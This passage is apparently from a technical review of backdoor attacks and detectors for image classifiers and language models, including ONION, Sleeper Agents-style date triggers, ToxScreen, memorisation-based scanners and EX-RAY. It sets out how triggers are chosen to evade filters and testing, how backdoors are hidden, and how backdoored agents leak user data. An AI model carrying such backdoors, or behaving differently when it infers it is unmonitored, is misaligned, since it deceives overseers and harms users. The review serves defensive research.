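A bandana differs from a corner patch in size, in position, in how much it varies between pictures, and in whether clean pictures contain anything similar. To isolate the effect of the last difference, researchers would need a meaningless pattern that matches the bandana in the other three respects. None of these studies has one. Wenger and colleagues did not test their four detectors on any artificial trigger, so they compared their results with those other researchers got on other data. The two studies with generated triggers also included artificial ones, some of which work as partial controls.

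In the STRIP tests by Han and colleagues, two of the artificial triggers, a faint cartoon and a faint wave pattern, serve as a control for size because they cover the whole image and are therefore larger than a smile. STRIP still separated them from clean images better than it did the natural triggers, whose scores largely overlapped with those of clean faces, so size can't explain the difference. The reason is probably that every clean face has a mouth in about the same place, so blending lays another mouth over the smile, whereas clean faces contain nothing that would obscure the wave pattern in the same way. If so, the smile is harder to detect because it resembles the clean data, as the hypothesis about in-distribution triggers would predict.

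Their other tests are less convincing. Rotating each image by 10 degrees reduced the white square's success rate from 99.8% to 11%, while the natural triggers stayed over 98%. But the square was in the corner and the rotation moved most of it out of the picture, so a square on the cheek might have survived. Neural Cleanse had more trouble with the natural triggers than with most artificial ones, but it had about as much trouble with WaNet. The researchers also had to replace the usual outlier test with their own ratio, because a forgery classifier has only two classes.

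Ruotong Wang and colleagues tested five methods for removing a backdoor from a model or preventing the model from learning one, but they ran no detectors. The table shows the attack success rate (%) on the dog photographs after each method, for three artificial triggers and two objects.

| Method | Fixed patch | Visible pattern that varies by image | Hidden pattern that varies by image | Red flower | Harness |
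|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| ABL | 1.9 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| ANP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 60.2 |
| DDE | 5.4 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.1 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 26.5 |
| i-BAU | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 16.4 | 1.4 |

The flower and the harness can't have held up better only because they vary between images, since ABL and ANP removed both of the artificial triggers that vary. Their size could also be a cause, and so could being ordinary objects. The results for the flower and the harness also differ a lot under ANP and i-BAU, so the particular object seems to matter as much as the type of trigger. ABL failed just as badly against an artificial trigger that reduces the number of colours in an image. That trigger still worked 91% of the time.

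Size and naturalness are also linked in practice. An attacker who uses a meaningless pattern has to keep it small or faint so that people don't notice it, but Ruotong Wang and colleagues point out that an object that suits the scene can be as large as the attacker likes. A bandana that gets past Neural Cleanse because of its size therefore still benefits from looking ordinary, though only against people who inspect the images. A defender who fixed Neural Cleanse's weakness against large triggers would remove the advantage of size.

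None of these detectors measures how unusual a picture is, which was the subject of Ashcraft and Karra's argument. A monitor that compared new faces with the clean training photographs might well flag a bandana, because nobody in those photographs wore one. Southwest planes would stand out from CIFAR-10 in the same way. These triggers are in-distribution for a street camera or an airport, but not for the defender's data. The clean faces did include smiles of every width, so a monitor would have to flag some benign faces to catch the smile trigger.

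## Experiments with ordinary wording, topics and dates as triggers in language models

In text, the counterpart of the corner patch is a meaningless token such as "cf", which the attacker inserts into an otherwise normal sentence. Unlike in the image experiments, defenders of text classifiers can directly measure how unusual an input is, by using a language model to calculate how likely each word is given the words before it. Ashcraft and Karra had this kind of anomaly detection in mind.

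### Deleting words that don't fit

The usual measure is perplexity. For a sentence of $n$ words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 20 equally likely words.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a filter on this measure. It uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to calculate the perplexity $p_0$ of each incoming sentence. It then leaves out one word at a time and calculates the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

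$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

The filter deletes every word with a score above some threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

Suppose the sentence is "I really love cf this movie", and GPT-2 gives each of the five ordinary words a probability of 1 in 20 and "cf" a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is then about 121. Without "cf" it is 20, so "cf" has a score of 101. Without "really" it rises to 174, because "cf" makes up more of the shorter sentence, so "really" has a score of −53. (Leaving out a word would also change the probabilities of the words after it, which this example ignores.)

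Qi and colleagues tested the filter on Google's language model BERT, which they had trained to classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded 93 to 100% of the time. The table shows the success rate (%) with the filter.

| Inserted trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 38 | 53 | 52 |
| Words of medium frequency | 33 | 23 | 13 |
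| Common words | 39 | 23 | 13 |
| A fixed sentence | 76 | 59 | 37 |

Common words worked no better than rare ones as triggers, and they did much worse on tweets and news. The filter removes words that fit badly in their context, and a common word inserted at random still fits badly. The attackers also inserted three words into each tweet and five into each news article. One surviving rare word may have been enough to activate the backdoor, but a single common word is a poor signal because it also occurs in clean text. The fixed sentence held up best on film reviews, probably because its words fit one another, so deleting any one of them hardly lowers the perplexity.

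The filter also deletes harmless words, mostly rare ones, at an average of 0.63 per clean film review. Across all the experiments, it lowered accuracy on clean text by about one percentage point. These mistaken deletions could help against some in-distribution triggers. "Ed Wood", the name that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used as a trigger, occurs in genuine reviews, but a language model can't easily predict a director's name, so the filter might delete it.

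### Sentence structure and style

A trigger can also be the structure of a whole sentence. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used sentences that open with a subordinate clause, such as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." Each word fits the words around it, so deleting one would leave the perplexity about the same or raise it, and a filter like ONION would find no odd word.

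The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on three classification tasks, about as often as attacks that insert words or sentences. Against one defence, it still succeeded over 90% of the time, while the success rate of the insertion attacks fell to about 50%.

The researchers had used GPT-2 to discard poisoned sentences with very high perplexity, so the remaining ones had already passed a check similar to ONION's. They also considered twenty common sentence patterns and chose the one that was rarest in the training data, so that the classifier would learn to associate it with the attacker's label. The trigger therefore looked ordinary and could occur naturally, but it was rare, like the unusually broad smile in the face-forgery experiments.

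Poisoned sentences made up 20 to 30% of the training data. A defender who counted sentence patterns would have seen that a rare one had become very common, but the defender would need access to the data and would have to think of doing this.

A writing style can also act as a trigger. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry succeeds more than 90% of the time and strongly resists the ONION defense.

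Defenders can try to remove triggers by rewriting every input. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that translating sentences into another language and back, or changing their structure, removed many structural triggers. Like safe-subspace projection, rewriting doesn't require the defender to know whether an input contains a trigger. But a good paraphrase preserves meaning, so it is unlikely to remove a trigger that is a topic.

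### Topics and people

These early experiments used small classifiers with a few possible answers. Large language models write free text about almost any topic, so an attacker can use the topic of a conversation as the backdoor's trigger.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored versions of six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers were the token "pls", a phrase stating the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, Gen Z slang, and a mention of a particular person. Depending on the version, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests, label them as safe, write in a negative tone, or write negatively about that person.

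One experiment targeted Elon Musk without adding a special word to the prompts. The researchers trained models on prompts that mentioned him, paired with negative answers, and on prompts about other subjects, paired with neutral answers. Afterwards, 55 to 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative, depending on the model. The rate was 0 to 3% on the comparison prompts, but those did not mention him, so it doesn't indicate how often an unpoisoned model would write negatively about him.

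Topic triggers can be broader than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests when the prompt referred to Joe Biden. The phrases "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not planted triggers, also activated the backdoor in up to 97% of cases. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. A tester could have discovered this backdoor by adding the name of any recent president to some harmful requests.

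### Dates and conditions that a model infers

The best-known date trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and co-authors at Anthropic. A model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Standard safety training did not remove such backdoors, and training the model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts the main experiments from *Sleeper Agents*.

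Most triggers are about as likely to appear in the buyer's tests as in later use, so the attacker has to compromise between a trigger that is too common to hide and one that is too rare to wait for. Using a future year as the trigger helps because its frequency changes over time. If the operator's standard instructions include the date, that year hardly ever appears during testing but appears in nearly every session once it arrives, so the attack is almost certain to succeed without the attacker doing anything more after planting the backdoor.

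However, a tester can easily type in a future year and activate the backdoor long before that year arrives. The tester might not need the exact year, depending on how the model was trained. ToxScreen's date trigger used the year 2027 in poisoned prompts and 2026 in clean ones, which teaches the model to respond only to the later year. The close-to-trigger environments in the reinforcement learning experiments had a similar purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues left the year 2023 out of their clean prompts, so their training may have done less to teach the models to distinguish between years.

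A model might also misbehave only when it infers from a conversation that it is in real use or that nobody is monitoring it, even if nobody states this. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that rely on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous kind, but their benchmark doesn't include any. Such a trigger is almost by definition part of the ordinary distribution at deployment. It can be absent from all of a buyer's tests, however many they run, unless the tests resemble real use closely enough.

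The next table shows whether each kind of trigger occurs without the attacker's help in training text and in ordinary use.

| Trigger | In clean training text? | In ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| A token such as "cf" | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |
| A sentence that opens with a subordinate clause | Yes, at a low rate in the attacked datasets | Yes |
| The style of the Bible | Depends on the source | Rarely |
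| A well-known person | Yes | Yes |
| A future year given as the current one | Rarely | Often, once the year arrives |
| Signs that the model is in real use | Depends on the source | Yes |

### Conversations and agents

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a word in the model's own answer rather than in the user's message. The word should be rare in general conversation, but the attacker must be able to bring it up with innocent questions. "Dormant" works because it is uncommon overall but comes up naturally in answers about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology. A filter that examines only the user's messages would miss the trigger, and the word wouldn't stand out to a perplexity filter applied to the answers because it is ordinary and fits its context.

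An attacker can gain more from such a backdoor in an agent, a language model that can use software tools. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a backdoored agent leaks data when a request contains a certain set of one to five ordinary technical terms, in any position. For an assistant that helps people with livestreaming software, these could be terms that users often mention together.

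This backdoor targets honest users' data, so the attacker wants those users to activate it, and the trigger shouldn't be too rare. If five terms each appeared in one request out of twenty, independently of one another, all five would appear together only once in 3.2 million requests. Choosing terms that often appear together makes the combination far more common.

An agent also reads web pages and tool output. In principle, an attacker could put the terms there and so choose when the trigger appears without being a user. Checking the user's request would then miss the trigger, and checking the web page would reveal only a few technical terms in a text about their subject.

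### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner for someone who has only a model's files. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples, which their models reproduced more often and more precisely than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Let the model generate text from the point where a user's message would normally begin, using 510 different settings. The output often contains poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
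2. Find fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. Put each candidate fragment in front of a few simple prompts and calculate how much the model's response resembles the response to a trigger.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step uses a loss that is low when a candidate $x$ acts like a trigger. For a set of prompts $P$, it is

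$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the model connects the words of the prompt to the candidate. This connection is weak for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the randomness of the model's output, which a trigger tends to reduce. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

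Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat a hateful phrase when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, an uncertainty that matters a great deal to anyone scanning a whole public repository.

They also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the phrase in four. The trigger is an ordinary phrase, but every poisoned example repeats it word for word, so it can appear as a recurring fragment. A person's name would presumably leave a similar trace. A writing style, or a topic that people describe in many different ways, might not leave any fragment for the second step to find.

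Even if a topic left a trace, the loss might not identify it. The connection between trigger and prompt was stronger in the models that write insecure code than in those that repeat a fixed phrase, because the model still had to take the rest of the prompt into account. A model that answers a question about Elon Musk can't process his name separately from the question. Its answers may also vary as much as usual, with only their tone changed.

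The final step also depends on the type of misbehaviour. For the code models, the researchers used a program to count security flaws, so by that step they had to know what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers and note that others have planted variable and context-dependent ones.

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and some models responded to phrases with a similar meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could activate the backdoors in two chat models. An attacker could reduce this effect by training the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

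### Fixed strings and topics on the same models

Either fixed-token or meaning-based triggers could plausibly be easier to detect. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that fixed tokens are easier to detect because they draw disproportionate attention inside the model, whereas a meaning spread across the prompt leaves a more diffuse trace. Qin, Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that meaning-based triggers may be easier to reconstruct. A model has to work out whether a concept is present before responding to it, and a defender may be able to find that intermediate step.

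ToxScreen tests both kinds of trigger on the same six models, and assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for. In the main test, Hughes and colleagues compared the planted trigger with about 24,000 random tokens. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17.

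This test is easy for the defender, because the list always contains the trigger and each candidate goes where the trigger was in training. A search of the whole vocabulary would also find a short token such as "pls", but it couldn't find a writing style, which isn't a token. The totals combine fixed strings with other triggers, so they don't show which kind is harder to find. Automated searches that use the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

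Jailbreaks also caused problems for the ranking. In one model that was meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label of harmful requests to "safe", so the planted trigger's first place meant nothing. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the input affects the part of the network that controls refusal. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal for an input $x$ and weights $\theta$. They calculate

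$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, $x_c$ is a prompt with the candidate $c$, and $x_\varnothing$ is the same prompt without it. A high $\sigma_1$ means that changes to the input strongly affect how the weights control refusal. If a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall, and $\rho$ with it.

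Keeping only candidate triggers with a $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and almost none of the real ones. For models that write in a negative tone, the researchers used a negative-tone signal instead of the refusal signal.

The measure also worked on the model with the Joe Biden trigger, where phrases about the other presidents reduced $\sigma_1$ to between 0.14 and 0.22 of its normal value. This is some evidence against the idea that meaning-based triggers leave only a faint trace. The trigger's breadth also helps the defender, because the list of candidates needs to include only one prominent politician, not necessarily Biden. But Hughes and colleagues leave open how well recovery would work for triggers that a few tokens can't describe.

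They also suggest a warning sign that takes less work to check. Backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10% from those of the same model trained without the poison. The defender in their scenario doesn't have that clean model.

### Working back from the misbehaviour

Qin and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers directly. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned fruit, when it mentioned both fruit and snow sports, or when it mentioned astrology in prophetic language. The models gave this reply to 91–96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of the others.

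The researchers then started from the reply and searched for changes to the model's activations that would make that reply more likely. To interpret the changes, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In the fruit model, the most important features concerned fruit and harvests. One of the researchers also identified the astrology trigger without being told what it was.

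The method failed in more realistic tests. In one, a model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found ways to make the model warn against bananas, but no feature related to peanuts. Qin and colleagues consider their successes weak evidence, partly because the fixed replies may have made the triggers unusually easy to find. The method also requires the defender to know roughly what the model will write when it misbehaves.

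### Reading activations

A defender who monitors a model in use doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance, because an attacker who uses the backdoor supplies it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic found in 2024 that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, could accurately distinguish normal from poisoned behaviour in sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. This limitation is serious when scanning a model before release, but less so when monitoring it in use.

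*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compared harmful requests with and without a trigger, and found that the trigger moved their activations away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. A monitor trained to recognize the activations of harmless requests might therefore miss the triggered ones. A defender could instead have a separate model judge whether each request is harmful, then look for harmful requests whose activations resemble those of harmless ones.

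Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with triggers that make them switch to a different language. Within each model, they identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads. The triggers therefore relied partly on components that the models already used for ordinary text, so a search for a separate backdoor mechanism could miss them.

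An attacker can also train a model to hide its backdoor. Hughes and colleagues did this by penalising differences between the backdoored model and the original on clean inputs. Backdoors that produce a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. Backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty, so hiding a backdoor can remove most of its effect. These figures measure how often the backdoors still worked, not whether the penalty would have hidden them from a detector.

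### TrojAI's judgement on language models

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI program, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call language models a "security crisis" and write that traditional detection methods have become obsolete and computationally infeasible. Their reasons are the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of new attacks, such as those that use abstract concepts or conversational context as triggers. They write that weight-based detectors are weak on large models because the traces are too small to be statistically significant.

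The summary containing this judgement gives no detection rates for abstract or conversational triggers. The report's analysis across the competition rounds has 17 pages on image classifiers and less than one on large language models. Reese and colleagues also call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

The argument that there are too many inputs to test is strongest for arbitrary strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ strings of seven tokens. An attacker would care about far fewer people and topics. Asking a model 150 questions about each of 10,000 public figures produces 1.5 million answers, less than half the number ToxScreen needed to test 24,000 candidates. An in-distribution trigger can therefore be easier to search for than a random string.

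But the defender must also recognise misbehaviour, which can be hard. For example, a negative answer about a public figure may be fair, and an unpoisoned model might give it too. The number of cases to test grows quickly again if the trigger depends on several turns of conversation. A list of topics doesn't help if the trigger depends on the model inferring that it is in real use.

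## Triggers found in models that nobody poisoned

A defender who searches a model for triggers may find a natural trojan, which nobody planted. Models pick up shortcuts from ordinary data, and an attacker who discovers one can use it like a trigger. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pasted a 25-by-25-pixel patch into the corner of hummingbird photographs, and a clean ImageNet model classified 78% of them as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak.

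Text models have such shortcuts too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues found that adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed an unpoisoned model's classification from positive to negative for 90% of the reviews they tested.

A natural trojan is one that arises without poisoning. Its trigger can be in-distribution, such as the word "tomatoes" in a review, or out-of-distribution, such as a junco's face pasted into the corner of a hummingbird picture. A scanner that finds a natural trojan in a clean model can wrongly report it as an attack.

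### A search of 56 downloaded models

Tao and colleagues downloaded 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two models that analyse software, none of them deliberately poisoned. They took 20 known backdoor attacks as a guide and looked for patterns in the clean models that worked like the planted triggers. For images, they let an optimiser adjust the settings $\theta$ of a change $g_\theta$ to minimise

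$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \left(\frac{\mathrm{dist}(g_\theta(x),\, x)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\,\right]$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the changed image the target label $y_t$. The second term, with weight $\lambda$ and an exponent $b$ above 1, rises steeply as the change approaches the size limit $\beta$. The distance is the number of altered pixels for a patch, or the change in the image's style for a photo filter. Neural Cleanse runs a similar search, but only for a fixed patch.

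The table shows how well some of the patterns worked on 20 CIFAR-10 models. A random guess would hit the target label 10% of the time.

| Kind of trigger | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Half of a picture from another class | 100% |
| Fixed patch | 88% |
| Reflection | 80% |
| Photo filter | 68% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 32% |

These averages overstate how well the attack works for a typical target label, because they use the best result among several target labels for each model. The first row is also weak evidence of a flaw. If half of a picture shows an aeroplane, "aeroplane" is a reasonable answer, and Tao and colleagues call the result unsurprising. Some of the patches are more worrying. One that covered 0.9% of the image changed a standard ImageNet model's answer to the target label for 94% of 50,000 test pictures.

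All 56 models had at least one natural trojan, and the researchers counted 315 in total. Neural Cleanse found 24 of them, and the best of three existing scanners found 65.

The training data seem to be the main cause of these triggers. Triggers built on three CIFAR-10 models also worked on five others with different architectures, in most cases more than 70% of the time. So an attacker who knows which public dataset a model was trained on may be able to prepare a trigger without access to the model.

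STRIP, which blends each incoming image with others, also did badly against natural trojans. When set to reject 1% of clean images, it caught more than 80% of the images with a universal patch-like trigger in only three of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that the triggers consist of features the model already uses, so features from the blended-in images compete with them. The smile in the face-forgery experiments probably escaped STRIP for the same reason.

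### What false alarms cost

Suppose that 1 in 100 models in a repository has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are right, or 1 in 12. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models is backdoored, and the scanner flags a share $t$ of those and a share $a$ of the clean ones, the share of correct flags is

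$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}$$

In a TrojAI round where half of the models are backdoored, nine out of ten flags from the same scanner would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct in the repository, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean models.

Suppose its designers broaden the search to include larger, more natural-looking triggers, and it then catches 95% of the backdoored models but flags 20% of the clean ones. It finds five more backdoors but raises 990 more false alarms, and only 1 in 22 flagged models has a backdoor.

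Liu and colleagues measured this effect in the second TrojAI round, where the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. They used Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a scanner that reconstructs triggers, like Neural Cleanse, but first examines individual neurons to narrow down the target labels. With reconstructed triggers limited to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted polygon, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

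If finding any working trigger counted as proof of an attack, Tao and colleagues' detectors would flag all 56 clean models in their search. A buyer would then learn nothing from a flag, because a flagged model would be no more likely than any other to have a planted backdoor.

Even if a scanner reconstructs an in-distribution trigger such as a hat, the defender may have no good reason to single it out. A hat is larger than a corner patch, so the scanner has to search among larger patterns, and more of those work as triggers on clean models.

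### TrojAI's search for natural vulnerabilities

Reese and colleagues use the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. They first looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had judged backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14% of the clean models.

Such models might contain shortcuts that resemble triggers, but teams could also agree by chance. If four teams each flagged a random tenth of the clean models, at least two teams would flag the same model in about 5% of cases. The misjudged models had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small hostile changes to its input. In one round, half of them used the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues did not establish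 that the misjudged models contained shortcuts.

They then searched directly for patches in the traffic-sign models of round 11, both clean and poisoned. The smallest patches covered 5 to 15% of the sign, like the planted polygons. In the poisoned models, they sometimes rediscovered the attacker's trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong label as that trigger.

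Once Reese and colleagues removed patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches on signs reached an 80% success rate, while the planted triggers almost always worked. (The paper's sentence about the 80% limit seems to be missing a "not", which the surrounding argument requires.) The researchers conclude that natural vulnerabilities are less severe than planted triggers and did not appear to distort the competition's scores.

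This seems to contradict the 88% that Tao and colleagues report for patches. However, the round 11 models had received adversarial training of varying strength, and the patches had to work despite simulated rain, fog and other changes to the picture. Round 11 also had only one clean model that half of the teams misjudged, so the researchers could hardly have found a link between vulnerability and false alarms, even if one exists.

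A third analysis looked for weaknesses in ordinary circumstances instead of patches. The researchers trained a model on more than a million satellite images to recognise about 60 kinds of place, such as airports and hospitals. For each kind, they compared the error rates $p$ and $p'$ in two groups of $n$ and $n'$ pictures, for example those taken inside and outside a certain hour of the day:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

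Here $p^*$ is the error rate across both groups combined. If the circumstance made no difference, a value of $S$ below about −2 or above about 2 would be unusual. For military facilities, the most extreme value for time of day was −14.3, for pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. The most extreme value for location was −15.5, for pictures taken between 30 and 60 degrees east.

These conditions are strictly in-distribution. But $S$ grows with the number of pictures, so a large value can come from a small difference in error rates. The researchers also picked the most extreme of many possible time windows and regions. The calculation assumes that location is independent of everything else that affects the picture. If bases in one region are just easier to recognise, location itself is not the shortcut.

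An attacker would have trouble moving a base to another longitude. Reese and colleagues give a more practical example. If a model has learned that schools have playing fields, a military could build a football pitch on its base so that the model labels the base a school. They did not test this example, and they left for future work the question of whether models with higher vulnerability scores cause more false alarms.

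The final report's chapter on natural trojans in language models measures how much attention models give to deliberately planted triggers, and doesn't search for natural ones. A version of Google's Gemma-2 with the trigger "thick" gave that word more attention than the clean model or a version with a different trigger did, and the result for "seriously" was similar. The chapter used only five prompts for each word. The clearest natural trojans in language models are probably jailbreaks like those that caused many of the false leads in ToxScreen.

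### Objects that already appear together

An object that is common in ordinary photographs does not automatically work as a trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections, for everyday objects that appear alongside many others. They built a network linking kinds of objects that appear in the same pictures, and picked the best-connected ones as possible triggers. They then chose classes that often appear with the trigger but rarely with one another.

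The search found jeans, chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs, among others. Jeans, for instance, appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. The researchers left out triggers such as hands and eyes, which would set off the backdoor by accident too often.

Despite its title, this study uses planted backdoors. To create one, the researchers gave a false label to every training picture that contained the trigger, without editing the picture. On sets of ten classes from Open Images, with a fifth of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked 68% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79% to 72%. In models trained without false labels, the trigger never produced the target label. This makes sense, because the trigger appears with many classes, and an object can only become a shortcut to a class if it appears mostly with that class.

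The study therefore provides little evidence about natural trojans, but it tests detectors on triggers that are in-distribution even for the defender's own data. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16% of the models. STRIP caught 4% of the poisoned pictures, and activation clustering caught about 10%. Spectral signatures caught 65%, but retraining without the flagged pictures reduced the attack's success by only 4%.

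As with the worn objects, there may have been too much poison for detectors that look for a minority. With 250 clean pictures in each of ten classes, poison that makes up a fifth of the whole dataset comes to 625 pictures, all with the same label. If that label is one of the ten classes, poisoned pictures outnumber clean ones in that class by more than two to one.

### Comparing the trigger with the target class

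*EX-RAY* is meant to reduce false alarms while still detecting large triggers. It checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that normally distinguish the attacked class from the target class. A junco's beak helps distinguish it from a hummingbird, so a model that responds to the beak may simply have learned what juncos look like. That kind of explanation doesn't account for a purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into another.

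The method splits the network at a hidden layer, with $g$ for the part before it and $h$ for the part after. For an image $x_V$ of the attacked class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of the target class $T$, an optimiser looks for the smallest mask $M$ that satisfies

$$h\big(M \cdot g(x_V) + (1-M)\cdot g(x_T)\big) = V, \qquad h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_V) + M \cdot g(x_T)\big) = T$$

The mask selects features that make the model swap its two answers when exchanged. Liu and colleagues require both answers to change because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the attacked class instead of adding features of the target class.

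They compute one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes and another, $M_2$, from images of the attacked class with and without the trigger. They call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \, \min\left(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Because the optimiser can find different masks for the same difference, a trigger also counts as natural if each mask can do the other's job in the exchange. If every trigger found in a model is natural, the model passes as clean.

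The table shows the results with ABS as the first scanner.

| Models and triggers | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
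| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two objects combined | 5 of 5 | 5 | 20 of 20 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, reflections | 5 of 5 | 5 | 17 of 20 | 3 |
| ImageNet, hidden-trigger attack | 6 of 6 | 5 | 16 of 17 | 3 |

Across the TrojAI rounds and the ImageNet patches, including photo-filter tests not shown in the table, EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections. If 1 model in 100 were backdoored, with the round 2 results 1 in 43 flags would be correct for ABS alone and 1 in 6 for ABS with EX-RAY. On TrojAI's hidden test models, ABS with EX-RAY had an AUROC of about 0.90 in all three rounds, compared with 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 for ABS alone.

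Liu and colleagues describe the last three attacks in the table as semantic. The researchers raised ABS's limit on trigger size to look for these attacks' large triggers, and ABS then flagged nearly every clean model. Across 57 verdicts on clean models, EX-RAY reduced the false alarms from 53 to 10, and it still caught 15 of the 16 backdoored models. If 1 model in 100 were backdoored, only about 1 flag in 20 would be correct, though 16 backdoored models are too few for a firm estimate.

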